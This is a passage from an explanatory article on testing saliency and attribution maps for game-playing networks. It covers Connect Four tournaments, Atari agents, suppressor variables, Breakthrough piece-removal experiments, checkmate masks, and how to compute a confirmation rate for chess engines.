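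The entrants included plain gradients and several methods from the same family. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. LRP, DeepTaylor and DeepShap use special rules to pass scores back through the network, and DeepShap is designed to approximate Shapley values. The Frank–Wolfe method uses the optimisation algorithm of that name to search for a small set of colours that preserves the probability of the chosen move. Wäldchen and colleagues published the full results in their conference slides. The last column below averages each row over all eight opponents.

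| How the visible colours were chosen | Win rate against a player with all colours | Win rate against a random half | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All colours visible | – | 0.935 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.254 | 0.861 | 0.59 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 0.294 | 0.848 | 0.58 |
| DeepShap | 0.263 | 0.871 | 0.58 |
| Plain gradient | 0.217 | 0.819 | 0.50 |
| DeepTaylor | 0.226 | 0.805 | 0.50 |
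| LRP | 0.167 | 0.810 | 0.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.113 | 0.676 | 0.31 |
| Random half | 0.065 | – | 0.17 |

All of the methods beat random selection, most of them easily, so the maps contain information about what this network needs. The top three are too close to rank, because every win rate in their games against one another was between 0.496 and 0.503, and chance alone produces errors of about 0.016 over 1,000 games. Their lead over plain gradients, LRP and DeepTaylor is clearer. The comparison did not include Shapley sampling.

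Guided backpropagation failed the random-weights check from the previous section, which plain gradients passed. But here it won 58% of its games against plain gradients and also did well at finding the three winning discs. A method can apparently produce useful maps of a trained network even if its maps change too little when someone scrambles the weights.

The Frank–Wolfe method did as well as any other method in the tournament but was worse than partial Shapley values at finding the winning discs. Wäldchen and colleagues explain that it often chose discs that led PI-50 to the right move for a different reason. Such discs still score well in a tournament, which measures whether the visible colours are enough to produce good moves, not whether they are the ones behind the original choice. This is a milder form of the problem with the II-map. A method that already had the full board chose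 the colours, so they can hint at the answer even to a player that has never learned a code.

Shapley sampling was also much less reliable at finding the winning discs than DeepShap, guided backpropagation, plain gradients and LRP, which are all cruder methods. Satisfying good axioms and using familiar inputs wasn't enough to make it the best method, at least with a policy that behaved so erratically when little of the board was visible.

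### Why the scheme doesn't transfer to chess

Wäldchen and colleagues considered chess but decided against it because their method needs a player that can make legal moves without knowing everything. In Connect Four, Go and Hex, the player only needs to know which squares are occupied. In chess and checkers, the legal moves also depend on the colour and type of each piece. A chess player told only that e1 is occupied can't tell whether a move from e1 to e8 is legal, so a bad result might reflect an illegal move rather than a poor understanding of the position.

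In their slides, they suggest extending the approach by filtering out illegal moves before the player chooses. In chess, though, the filter would reveal some of what the mask hides. White has 14 legal moves in the back-rank position. Even if the player saw no pieces, a list of legal moves containing e1 to e8 would reveal a rook or queen on e1 and an open path up the file. The list would also include king moves from g1 to f1 and h1 but not to f2, g2 or h2. From this, the player could infer that Black controls the second rank, which is most of what there is to know about the rook on a2.

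## The view that a map is only a hypothesis

All the methods so far produce scores, which a person then has to turn into an explanation. Puri and colleagues do this for a position in which Stockfish captures on d6 with a rook. They write that their map illustrates the key idea: once Black's rook recaptures, White's bishop pins it to the king. The idea of a pin is their interpretation of the scores, which come from running Stockfish.

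Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue that this last step is usually untested. They studied agents that play Atari games and concluded that a saliency map can suggest a hypothesis about an agent but can't confirm it.

### A survey of 46 claims

Among 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about how a game-playing agent behaves. All 46 claims in these papers treated a marked area as something the agent focuses on, and 40 also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

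The three tested claims come from two papers, and the tests supported all of them. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. When they inverted a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues inferred that a submarine agent hadn't learned to surface for air, and in further games it mostly died of suffocation.

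The survey shows that researchers rarely checked such claims, but it doesn't show that the claims were false. It also covers few papers, and 17 of the 46 claims come from one of them. Some claims were too vague to check. One paper reported that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, which would be hard to refute by experiment. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still typically draw maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

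### Three kinds of change

Atrey and colleagues accept that many maps already come from experiments, such as blurring part of the screen and measuring how the output changes, but they object to the kind of change these experiments make. They distinguish three kinds by what each alters besides the picture.

| Kind of change | State of the game | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Adding noise to the picture |
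| Semantics-preserving | Different | Same | Reflecting the scene |
| Fat-hand | Different | Different | Moving the player somewhere else |

Most saliency maps are made by distorting the network's input, for example by blurring a patch of it. Such a distortion may be a "fat-hand" change, a term from research on causation for one that alters more than the experimenter intended. The game could never produce a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may mean little.

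In chess, the network receives the position itself, so deleting a piece does change the state of the game. Distortions are limited to inputs such as the fractional pieces, like half a rook, that integrated gradients uses. Deletion is more likely to be a "fat-hand" change, meaning one that alters several things at once. For example, removing the f7 pawn opens an escape square but also reduces Black's material.

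To test an explanation, Atrey and colleagues recommend first writing it in a fixed form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

The researcher then changes the game while preserving the concept, and checks whether the saliency follows the concept. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong or too broad.

### Tunnels in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations on agents they had trained for 40 million iterations. They used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object, so the game's own code drew each altered screen.

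In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks. Successful agents often open a gap in the bricks, called a tunnel, and send the ball through it to hit the top rows. Saliency maps often mark the tunnel. The explanation being tested was that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and so moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it.

The researchers shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel without closing it. If the explanation were right, the tunnel should have stayed about equally salient. Instead, its saliency fell when it moved left and rose when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, the tunnel's distance from it might have explained this, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. In another version, they reflected the ball, paddle and bricks together. Neither change restored the original pattern. They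 conclude that the tunnel's high saliency depended heavily on where it was.

The paper supports this with plots and example maps but no statistical test. The experiment also measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent may well aim at tunnels on the side where it usually makes them, since the paper rejects only the idea that it aims at every possible tunnel.

### The score display and the enemies in Amidar

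Amidar is a game like Pac-Man, where the player must cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character. The agent may have used the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and the same score tends to appear at the same point in play.

The researchers changed the number on the display in four ways and averaged the results of 50 runs of 1,000 timesteps for each change. The agent earned less reward under every change, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the display stayed close to normal. The table shows how strongly the change in reward correlated with the change in saliency for three kinds of map. Object maps are made by hiding one object at a time, blur maps by Greydanus's method, and gradient maps by using plain gradients.

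| What the display showed | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 | – |
| A new random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| One fixed number | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| 3,000 at first, then falling every step | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

Even the largest correlation accounts for only 8% of the variation. The paper's text states that all but one of the object-map correlations were statistically insignificant, but its appendix shows three of the four as significant. The published p-values match a calculation that treats the 1,000 timesteps as independent. The timesteps aren't independent, so the significance is exaggerated.

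The maps were right in one respect, although Atrey and colleagues present this as a failure of the maps. The maps marked the display, and changing the display altered how well the agent played, which would count as a success in a confirmation rate. But the maps didn't show how the agent used the number, or whether a particular change would get the agent killed.

Enemies close to the player seemed to have higher saliency, so the last explanation was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object maps showed no consistent link between saliency and distance across the five enemies. When the researchers then moved enemies closer and further away, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, and none was distinguishable from zero.

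The blur maps better show why moving the enemies was worthwhile. The paper reports no correlation for them, but its appendix shows that closer enemies had higher saliency in ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one enemy's saliency was still detectably correlated with its distance, at −0.13. Something else that varies with distance during a game, such as the enemy's place on the screen, probably produced most of the original pattern. The appendix also reports this test for gradient maps, but it lists every correlation as exactly 0 with a p-value of 0, which is impossible.

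These experiments cover three explanations in two games, and the researchers chose behaviours that looked atypical, interesting or popular. The experiments show that a plausible reading of a map can be wrong, but they do not measure how often this happens.

*Interpretability in Action* (2024), a later study of an agent that plays Minecraft, uses maps more cautiously, as an extra check on hypotheses. The researchers tested whether the agent would mistake a villager under a tree for part of the tree. The maps gave slightly more weight to a real tree nearby, but in one run the agent attacked the villager. Both kinds of map had passed the random-weights check.

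### A chess claim that could fail

Suppose a map of the back-rank position marks the pawns on f7, g7 and h7. An explanation in the recommended form might be that the three pawns are salient, so the network has learned that pawns can shut a king in on its back rank, and this results in a rook move to that rank.

This claim can only be about a single pass through a network such as Leela's, because a search finds Re8 by trying it and reaching the end of the game, whatever the network has learned about pawns. The claim makes several predictions about that pass.

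| Change to the position | Mating move | What should happen if the claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the board from left to right | Rd8 | Rd8 is as probable as Re8 was, and the pawns on a7, b7 and c7 are now salient |
| Move White's rook, Black's king and the three pawns one file to the left | Rd8 | Rd8 is the top move, and the pawns on e7, f7 and g7 are salient |
| Move the h7 pawn to h6 | None | Re8 becomes less probable, and the f7 and g7 pawns lose most of their saliency |
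| Replace the f7 pawn with a Black knight | Re8 | Re8 becomes less probable if only pawns count, but not if the network has learned that any piece can block the king |

Mirroring is the most exact of these changes because neither side can castle, so the mirrored position is the same game with the files renamed. Shifting is less exact because White's king and Black's other rook must stay in place. If the network passed the mirror test but failed the shift, it might have learned a pattern for a king on its usual castled squares, much as the Breakout agent may have learned about tunnels in only one place.

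Some networks pass the mirror test by construction. According to a comment in Stockfish's source code, the piece inputs are mirrored whenever necessary to keep the king on files e to h. In *NNUE Question*, Grant quotes a developer who tried this in 2021 and found that it halved the network's size. A left-right mirror leaves those inputs unchanged, so identical outputs wouldn't show that the network had learned anything general about pawns and kings.

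Without such a device, some mismatch is normal. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) rotated and reflected 200,000 positions without pawns, changes that shouldn't affect a position's value. Leela searched 400 nodes for each version. On a scale from −1 to 1, its evaluations of the versions differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.25 for 0.6%.

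A single pass is probably less consistent. In another test, Fluri and colleagues compared Leela's evaluations before and after its own recommended move, which should be nearly the same. They differed by more than 0.05 in 19.5% of cases with 400 nodes, but in 53.9% with one. A small change in a pawn's saliency after mirroring would therefore be weak evidence against the claim. A better test would set the threshold from the network's usual inconsistency and use many back-rank positions instead of one.

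### Features that say nothing about the answer

Atrey and colleagues question what a map reveals about an agent, while Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question what it reveals about the target, which is what the model was trained to predict. They argue that for most practical purposes, a map should mark a feature only if it is statistically associated with the target. Many popular methods break this rule because they also mark suppressor variables, which contain no information about the target but help the model remove noise from features that do.

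*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest example. One input is a signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and the other is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. The model recovers the signal exactly by subtraction:

ŝ = x₁ − x₂

The weights are 1 and −1, so the two inputs look equally important, although x₂ contains no information about s.

A chess version could estimate White's lead in material as 2W − T, where W is White's own material and T is the total on the board. If White has 20 of 35 points, Black has 15 and the lead is 5. If either side is equally likely to be ahead at any total, knowing T alone doesn't help predict who leads. But T is still necessary for calculating the lead, and setting it to zero in this example would change the estimate from 5 to 40.

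A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, one input contains the answer plus noise and the other contains only correlated noise. The ratio of the second weight to the first in the best linear model is

w₂/w₁ = −c · s₁/s₂

where c is the correlation between the two noise terms and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. With the variances used in the paper, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 makes the ratio −1.01, so the uninformative input has slightly more weight than the informative one.

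Haufe and colleagues list gradients, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME and Shapley values among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. The usual test of faithfulness is to delete a marked feature and check whether the model's predictions get worse. Deleting a suppressor does make them worse, so a method that marks suppressors passes the test.

This is a serious problem in medicine. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and a model uses age only to adjust for the normal rise in blood pressure with age. A doctor who saw a high score for age could wrongly conclude that age affects the disease. Someone with only the map also cannot tell such a model from one that has learned a misleading shortcut, as *Feature salience* (2026) points out for watermarks in pictures.

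The complaint is weaker when the question is why an engine chose a move. An engine that calculates 2W − T uses T, so an account of its calculation should include T. Association with the target is also a poor guide to a single position. Across many games, a Black pawn on f7 probably goes with slightly better results for Black, because it is extra material and shelters the king, but in the back-rank position it helps White give mate. *cc-Shapley* (2026) accepts the problem of suppressors but argues that scoring features one at a time isn't enough either, since some information exists only in combinations. The back-rank mate, for example, depends on four pieces at once.

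Haufe and colleagues' warning applies when people use maps to learn about chess itself, but the mistake is easier to catch in chess. Editing a patient's age in a computer changes only the data, whereas moving a pawn changes both the engine's input and the real position. One can therefore compare the engine's output with the correct result, worked out separately.

### The map-makers' answer

Developers of attribution methods can reply that they are explaining a program, and that a program's inputs cause its output however those inputs relate to the outside world. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend this view in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, where they distinguish an object's real properties from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Changing those numbers is a real intervention on the algorithm, and interpreting the result requires no causal theory of the outside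 world.

Their main example is a program that reads x₁ and ignores x₂, in data where the two are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. Suppose both are 1, and we calculate Shapley values. If we replace a hidden x₁ with a value that fits x₂, the inputs stay realistic, but x₂ gets a score of 0.25 even though the program never reads it. If we fill in x₁ at random, x₂ correctly gets zero, but the program sometimes receives x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1, a combination that never occurs in the data. In chess, keeping every altered board realistic can therefore give credit to pieces the engine ignores.

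*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) tested the two choices on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. Changing the features that the intervention-based scores ranked highest lowered the predicted risk far more than changing those that the realistic-data scores ranked highest. This supports using intervention-based scores to find what changes the model's output, but not to advise people on how to become safer borrowers. Haufe and colleagues accept that "explanation" can legitimately mean several things, and that a developer may only want to know which features a model uses.

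A perturbation map such as SARFA's already records the effects of specific changes to the board, so no further experiment is needed to establish them. This isn't true of an II-map, which describes a newly trained player. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally irrelevant only if no change to its value affects the outcome. By that definition, the empty squares between White's rook and e8 are also relevant to the mate, although a deletion map can't score them.

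People who make saliency maps often claim more than the interventions support. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues set out only to explore whether saliency could give insight into agents' decisions. Yet their work supplied eight of the 46 claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey, including one that an agent had learned "a sophisticated aiming strategy". Schuster and Boge (2025) take a middle position in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, writing that the perturbations behind attribution scores don't generally establish causal relations for the user, but can sometimes identify possible causes for later experiments to confirm.

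Much of the disagreement disappears once each statement is matched with the evidence it needs. For the f7 pawn, the statements might be these:

| Statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Deleting the pawn weakens the engine's preference for Re8 | The deletion itself |
| The preference depends on something blocking f7 | Replacing the pawn with other pieces |
| The network has learned that pawns can shut a king in | Mirrored and shifted versions of many such positions |
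| The network chooses Re8 because of that knowledge | Changes inside the network |

A deletion map is evidence only about what happens when a piece is removed. Atrey and colleagues tested claims about what an agent has learned, so a map can fail their tests and still be correct about removal.

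## How often marked pieces are confirmed

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often a marked piece proves to matter for Stockfish or Leela. Such a count could settle part of the disagreement among researchers over whether to treat a map as a hypothesis or as a set of measurements. Spinnato gives example positions but no test. Puri and colleagues report an AUC of 0.92 for SARFA, but this measures agreement with experts. Wäldchen and colleagues changed what the player saw in a Connect Four tournament, but they hid half the colours at once, so their results give no rate for single discs.

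Two experiments come closest to measuring a confirmation rate. One removes marked pieces in Breakthrough, a simpler board game than chess. The other compares maps for a chess network with the pieces that a checkmate depends on.

### Removing a piece in Breakthrough

In Breakthrough, each player starts with two rows of identical pieces, which move one square forward, straight or diagonally, and capture only diagonally. The first player to get a piece to the far row wins, and draws are impossible. The game suits deletion tests better than chess does because it has no king, so removing a piece rarely makes the position invalid, and every removal takes away the same amount of material.

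In *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2021) trained an AlphaZero-style network on 630,000 self-play games on a board with five columns and six rows. They had no formal measure of its strength, but it consistently beat its human opponents, including an expert-level chess player.

They used seven methods to map the network's value. Occlusion removes one piece at a time and records how the value changes. LIME, Shapley sampling and integrated gradients work as in the earlier sections. The paper's "gradient" method is input times gradient, according to its plot labels. DeepLIFT compares each network unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input, then passes the differences back to the pieces. Gradient Shap resembles integrated gradients but averages over sampled baselines.

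To collect 10,000 positions, the researchers stopped self-play games after 10 to 30 moves, counting each player's moves separately. The program then played two games from each position, one with the board unchanged and one without the piece that the map ranked highest among those of the player to move. They also tested removing the lowest-ranked piece. They sorted the positions into nine groups by the network's evaluation, and the table shows two of them. With nothing removed, the player to move won 51% of games in the balanced group and 90% in the winning group.

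| Method | Balanced, highest removed | Balanced, lowest removed | Winning, highest removed | Winning, lowest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 31% | 46% | 50% | 91% |
| LIME | 34% | 55% | 51% | 91% |
| DeepLIFT | 35% | 45% | 51% | 91% |
| Gradient Shap | 36% | 54% | 57% | 91% |
| Shapley sampling | 38% | 58% | 51% | 90% |
| Integrated gradients | 38% | 43% | 56% | 91% |
| Gradient | 49% | 52% | 66% | 91% |

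A winning player lost 40 percentage points when the piece ranked highest by occlusion was removed, and 24 when the piece ranked highest by the gradient was removed. In balanced positions, removing the gradient's top-ranked piece led to a loss of only two points. *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2021), an older study of a chess variant in which players can't see the opponent's pieces, also found gradients to be a weak guide to the effect of removal. It scored whole input planes, and higher gradient scores were only weakly correlated with a greater loss of performance when a plane was missing.

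A method can also identify the most important pieces well but the least important ones badly. In the balanced group, removing the piece that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the win rate by 13 points, while removing the one it ranked lowest lowered it by eight, a difference of only five points. For LIME, the difference was 21 points. Removing the piece that Shapley sampling ranked lowest raised the win rate from 51% to 58%. Pálsson's thesis suggests that losing a spare piece may help a player avoid zugzwang, a position in which any move makes things worse.

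Small differences in the table mean little. The paper gives no margins of error or group sizes. If each group held a ninth of the positions, the win rates would have standard errors of up to 1.5 percentage points.

### From win rates to a confirmation rate

Suppose a piece counts as confirmed if the player wins with it and loses without it. In the winning group, the player won 90% of the unchanged games and lost 50% of the games without occlusion's top piece. Both results must therefore have occurred in at least 40% of positions and at most 50%, which is the possible range for that piece's confirmation rate.

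The same calculation gives 34% to 44% for integrated gradients and 24% to 34% for the gradient. For the lowest-ranked pieces, the rate is at most 10% with any method. Chance could explain all of that, because two independent games, each with a 90% chance of winning, would produce a win followed by a loss 9% of the time.

Requiring the game's result to change is a strict test, since a player who is far ahead can lose an important piece and still win. It also tests the network, because an accurate map will mark a piece that the network overrates, and the game results won't confirm that piece. Game results have the advantage of being separate from the values that produced the map, so the test doesn't just repeat the map's own calculation, even for occlusion.

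### The missing control

Neither the paper nor the thesis reports what happens when the program removes a random piece, so we can't tell how much of occlusion's 40-point drop would have followed from removing any piece. The large gap between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pieces still shows that the maps contain information.

A rule that always marked the most advanced piece, without using the network, might also come close to the better maps. Pálsson and Björnsson didn't test such a rule, but they trained a second model to predict a piece's score from eight features, such as its row and whether another piece supports it. The row was the most important feature for all three methods they plotted. For Shapley sampling, its average contribution was 1.44, about five times that of the next feature.

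*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tests attribution methods on two hand-built networks that do the same task, detecting whether a string contains any of four sequences of symbols. The test repeatedly removes the highest-scoring symbol until the string contains none of the four sequences. On one network, plain gradients, input times gradient, LRP and integrated gradients all did about as badly as random removal, and only occlusion did much better. On the other network, integrated gradients came close to the best possible result. If the ranking of methods can change that much between two networks with the same task, the Breakthrough ranking may not hold for Leela or Stockfish.

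### Removing the least important pieces first

In their second test, Pálsson and Björnsson started from positions that the network evaluated as slightly better for the player to move. The program removed that player's pieces one by one, beginning with the lowest-ranked, and played on from each reduced position. With a good ranking, the win rate should stay high for as long as possible.

LIME and Shapley sampling clearly did best. Occlusion and the gradient did notably worse than the rest, even though losing occlusion's top piece had done the most harm in both groups above.

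Occlusion may have done poorly because some pieces are interchangeable. Like SARFA, it gives no credit to two pieces that guard the same square, so the test removes both early and leaves the square unguarded. Shapley sampling gives each guard some credit. This explanation assumes the program kept its original ranking as pieces were removed, which the paper doesn't specify.

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that LIME and Shapley sampling better capture how pieces interact. That is probably right, but the test also favours these methods, because both calculate their scores from boards with several pieces missing, and the test creates the same kind of board.

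### The piece that goes on to win

The third test uses finished games and removes no pieces. The researchers found the piece that reached the far row and looked up its score four moves before the end, again counting each player's moves separately. LIME and Shapley sampling tended to rate this piece highly. Occlusion did worst, and the gradient also did poorly.

Occlusion can do well on removal and badly here because a piece can win the game without being necessary for the win. Suppose White has a piece on each edge of the board, and Black can stop one of them but not both. Removing either piece would let Black stop the other. But if Black can stop neither, removing one leaves the other to win, so occlusion gives both a score near zero even though one of them makes the winning move. Shapley values would split the credit between them.

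These low scores don't reduce occlusion's result in the first test, because each method picks which piece to remove. Occlusion can pick the piece whose removal does the most damage, so its scores for the interchangeable pieces don't affect the result.

One of the paper's example maps shows a similar effect for a defending piece. White is to move and can win with the pieces on d4 and c3 alone. Black's piece on b4 stops White from winning in other ways. Because White wins with or without it, occlusion gives the b4 piece little importance, while LIME and Shapley sampling give it much more.

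A low score for the winning piece is therefore not always a mistake, since the player may have had another way to win. The published plot also shows scores only for the winning piece, so a method that gave every piece a high score would look good too.

### Comparing maps with the rules of checkmate

The rules of chess can supply the correct answer. For *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler (2022) collected 30 million positions from Lichess games, divided almost equally between no check, check and checkmate. They trained a convolutional network to tell the three apart, and it classified 99.02% of 10,000 new positions correctly. This work tests mapping methods on a chess task rather than on an engine, because the network doesn't choose moves or judge which side is better.

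For each checkmate, their program removed the pieces one at a time and marked a piece as essential if the position was no longer mate without it. After Re8 in the back-rank position, the essential pieces are the rook on e8 and the pawns on f7, g7 and h7. The mask has a one on the square of each essential piece and a zero everywhere else. For positions with check, the mask instead marks the squares where legal moves begin or end.

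Mücke and Pfahler reduced each map to one score per square and measured its correlation distance and Euclidean distance from the mask. Correlation distance is one minus the correlation, so a perfect match gives 0 and no correlation gives 1. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared errors. They also tested Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation.

| Method | Correlation distance, checkmate | Euclidean distance, checkmate | Correlation distance, check |
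|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.05 | 10.22 | 0.62 |
| Input times gradient | 0.28 | 4.85 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 2.78 | 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.39 | 29.27 | 0.49 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.40 | 11.70 | – |
| Guided Grad-CAM, first layer | 0.41 | 3.01 | – |
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 14.17 | 0.58 |

On checkmates, ablation (here, setting one input to zero at a time) ranks far above the other methods by correlation. By Euclidean distance, integrated gradients rank first and ablation ranks fourth.

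### How the choice of measure decides the winner

The two measures disagree because Euclidean distance depends on the scale of a map's scores and correlation doesn't. Suppose a mate has four essential pieces, and a map scores each of them 6 and every other square 0. The map marks exactly the right pieces, so its correlation distance is 0. But each of the four scores is 5 away from the mask's value of 1, so the map's Euclidean distance is √(4 × 5²) = 10.

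In a mate with four essential pieces, a blank map (all zeros) has a Euclidean distance of √4 = 2. That is lower, and therefore better, than the distance for the perfect map and the average of 2.78 for integrated gradients. A blank map scores better than that average in any mate with up to seven essential pieces. The paper also uses Chebyshev distance, which is the largest error on any single square. A blank map scores 1 on this measure, while the best method averages 1.95 for checkmates.

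This may have affected the published ranking. On positions with no check, first-layer Guided Grad-CAM has the best Chebyshev distance, 1.00, but the paper lists no correlation for it. Correlation is undefined when every square has the same score, so at least some of these maps were probably blank. Mücke and Pfahler conclude that Guided Grad-CAM was the closest method overall, but it may have scored well partly because some of its maps mark very little.

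Correlation is the better measure here, but it also needs a baseline. In a mate with 15 pieces on the board, five of them essential, a map that gave every piece the same score would have a correlation distance of 0.47, slightly better than the plain gradient's average of 0.53. Plain gradients give scores to empty squares, which probably accounts for some of their distance from the mask.

### Why ablation matches the mask

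The mask marks a piece as essential if removing it ends the mate, and ablation also scores a piece by removing it. If the network classified every altered board correctly, its checkmate output would drop only when an essential piece was removed, so ablation would match the mask almost automatically.

The result for positions with check supports this explanation. The mask there isn't based on removing pieces, and ablation's correlation distance rises to 0.62, the worst in that column. Ablation's lead on checkmates is therefore weak evidence that it explains networks better in general. The 0.05 is better evidence about this network, since it shows that the checkmate output mostly responds to missing pieces as the rules require.

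In one of the paper's examples, Black's queen on h5 checkmates White's king on h3. Black's pawn on f4 guards the escape square g3, and White's pawn occupies g2. Removing either pawn ends the mate. The paper shows four maps of this position, made with plain gradients, input times gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Only the king and queen stand out in all four, and both pawns have low scores.

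Mücke and Pfahler suggest that a queen near the king is an easy pattern to recognise, whereas recognising the pawns' roles requires looking a move ahead. It is more likely that the gradient maps failed to mark the pawns than that the network did not use them, because the network's output generally changes when an essential piece is removed. Removing the two pawns from this position would settle the question.

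A confirmation rate alone would not expose the omission, since a map that marked just the queen would score 100%.

### What a control looks like in chess

Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained image and video generators, rather than chess engines, to solve puzzles by marking a move on a picture of the board. For puzzles in which the solver can win an enemy piece, they compared the effect of removing that piece with the effect of removing another enemy piece as a control.

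| Piece removed | Drop in the strength of the chosen move, video model | Drop, image model |
|---|---|---|
| The piece that can be won | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Another enemy piece | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The result is convincing because the control shows that the models don't simply react to any missing piece. An attention map, which shows how much information each square contributes to the model's decision, would have been a poor guide to the image model. The map gave slightly more weight to the winnable piece than to the others, but it also did so before the model had any chess training.

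The researchers chose the winnable piece based on the type of puzzle, so these figures don't show how often a map's marked pieces are confirmed. The control could also be stricter. A piece worth winning is often valuable, so it would be useful to compare the effect of removing it with that of removing another piece of the same type.

### Calculating a confirmation rate for chess

The first step is to choose the output, the sample of positions and the number of pieces that count as marked before looking at any results. DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes a recommendation to use only cases where the model's prediction is correct and sufficiently confident. For chess engines, it would be better to report those positions separately than to discard the rest, since people often want an explanation when an engine seems to have gone wrong.

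For a question about move choice, one suitable output is the chosen move's lead over the best alternative:

A(s) = Q(s,â) − max Q(s,a), for a ≠ â

Here Q is a winning probability. A piece passes the test if changing it alters A by more than a threshold t when the engine searches for the same time as before. As with SARFA, the moving piece needs its own rule.

The threshold must exceed the amount the engine's evaluation normally varies between searches, which one can measure by repeating the search on the unchanged position. It should also be large enough to matter to a player. Razlighi and colleagues use five percentage points, the Lichess limit for an inaccuracy, to judge whether another move is as good as a puzzle's solution.

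Five points would be too low a threshold for questions about the overall evaluation. In an equal position, five points corresponds to about 55 centipawns on the Lichess curve, so removing almost any healthy pawn would pass. Another option is to set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the effects of random changes, so that about 5% of them would pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* instead reports how often an internal change lowers the log odds of Leela's top move by at least 1.5, and compares this with changes on random squares. A drop of 1.5 would take a move from 50% to 18%.

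Whatever the threshold, the confirmation rate needs a baseline. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) reports that shifting one king or pawn changed a language model's move in 96% of altered puzzles. If a changed move counted as confirmation, a map that marked kings and pawns at random would score about 96% on that test.

The back-rank position has the same problem. The map in the first section marked the three pawns and the rook on a2, and 75% of those marks passed the mate test. These are the only pieces on the board besides the kings and the moving rook. Marking pieces at random from these four would also average 75%, so the map's rate is not evidence that it identifies the pieces that matter for the mate.

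A map that always marks queens and rooks will often beat random marks simply because those pieces are valuable. A second baseline should therefore compare each marked piece with an unmarked piece of the same type and colour. A side usually has only one queen, so a marked queen can be compared with queens that the map left unmarked in similar positions.

Suppose a map marks three pieces in each of 100 positions and leaves 12 others unmarked, not counting kings or moving pieces. The results might look like this:

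| Pieces tested | Number | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| Unmarked, same type and colour | 300 | 105 | 35% |
| All unmarked | 1,200 | 240 | 20% |
| All pieces, the rate for random marks | 1,500 | 450 | 30% |

Changing the board confirms 70% of the marked pieces, 40 points more than for pieces marked at random. The lead over pieces of the same type is 35 points, so about five of the 40 points come from the map's tendency to mark more valuable pieces.

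Only 20% of the unmarked pieces passed, but there are so many of them that they account for 240 of the 450 pieces that matter. The map marked the other 210, or 47%. In the terms DFKI uses to compare explanations with known answers, the map has a precision of 70% and a recall of 47%. Marking fewer pieces often raises precision and lowers recall, so two maps are comparable only if they mark the same number of pieces or if the study reports both figures.

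Pieces from the same position aren't independent, because one tactic can make several of them essential at once. The margin of error should therefore be calculated by resampling whole positions, not individual pieces.

Maps made by deleting pieces also need to be checked by a different method, because repeating the map's own calculation would confirm every piece that scored above the threshold. Pálsson and Björnsson avoided this by playing the games to the end.

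## Which change to the board is a fair test

A confirmation rate also depends on what replaces the marked piece. In the back-rank position, deleting the f7 pawn prevents the mate, but replacing it with a black knight doesn't. Only the deletion confirms the mark on the pawn, even though both tests change a single square and leave a legal position.

Hammersborg and Strümke raise the main objection to deleting a piece, which is that it changes the whole character of the position. But they accept that asking which pieces are necessary helps in both evaluating and playing a position, and the chess teachers Spinnato cites rely on the same question.

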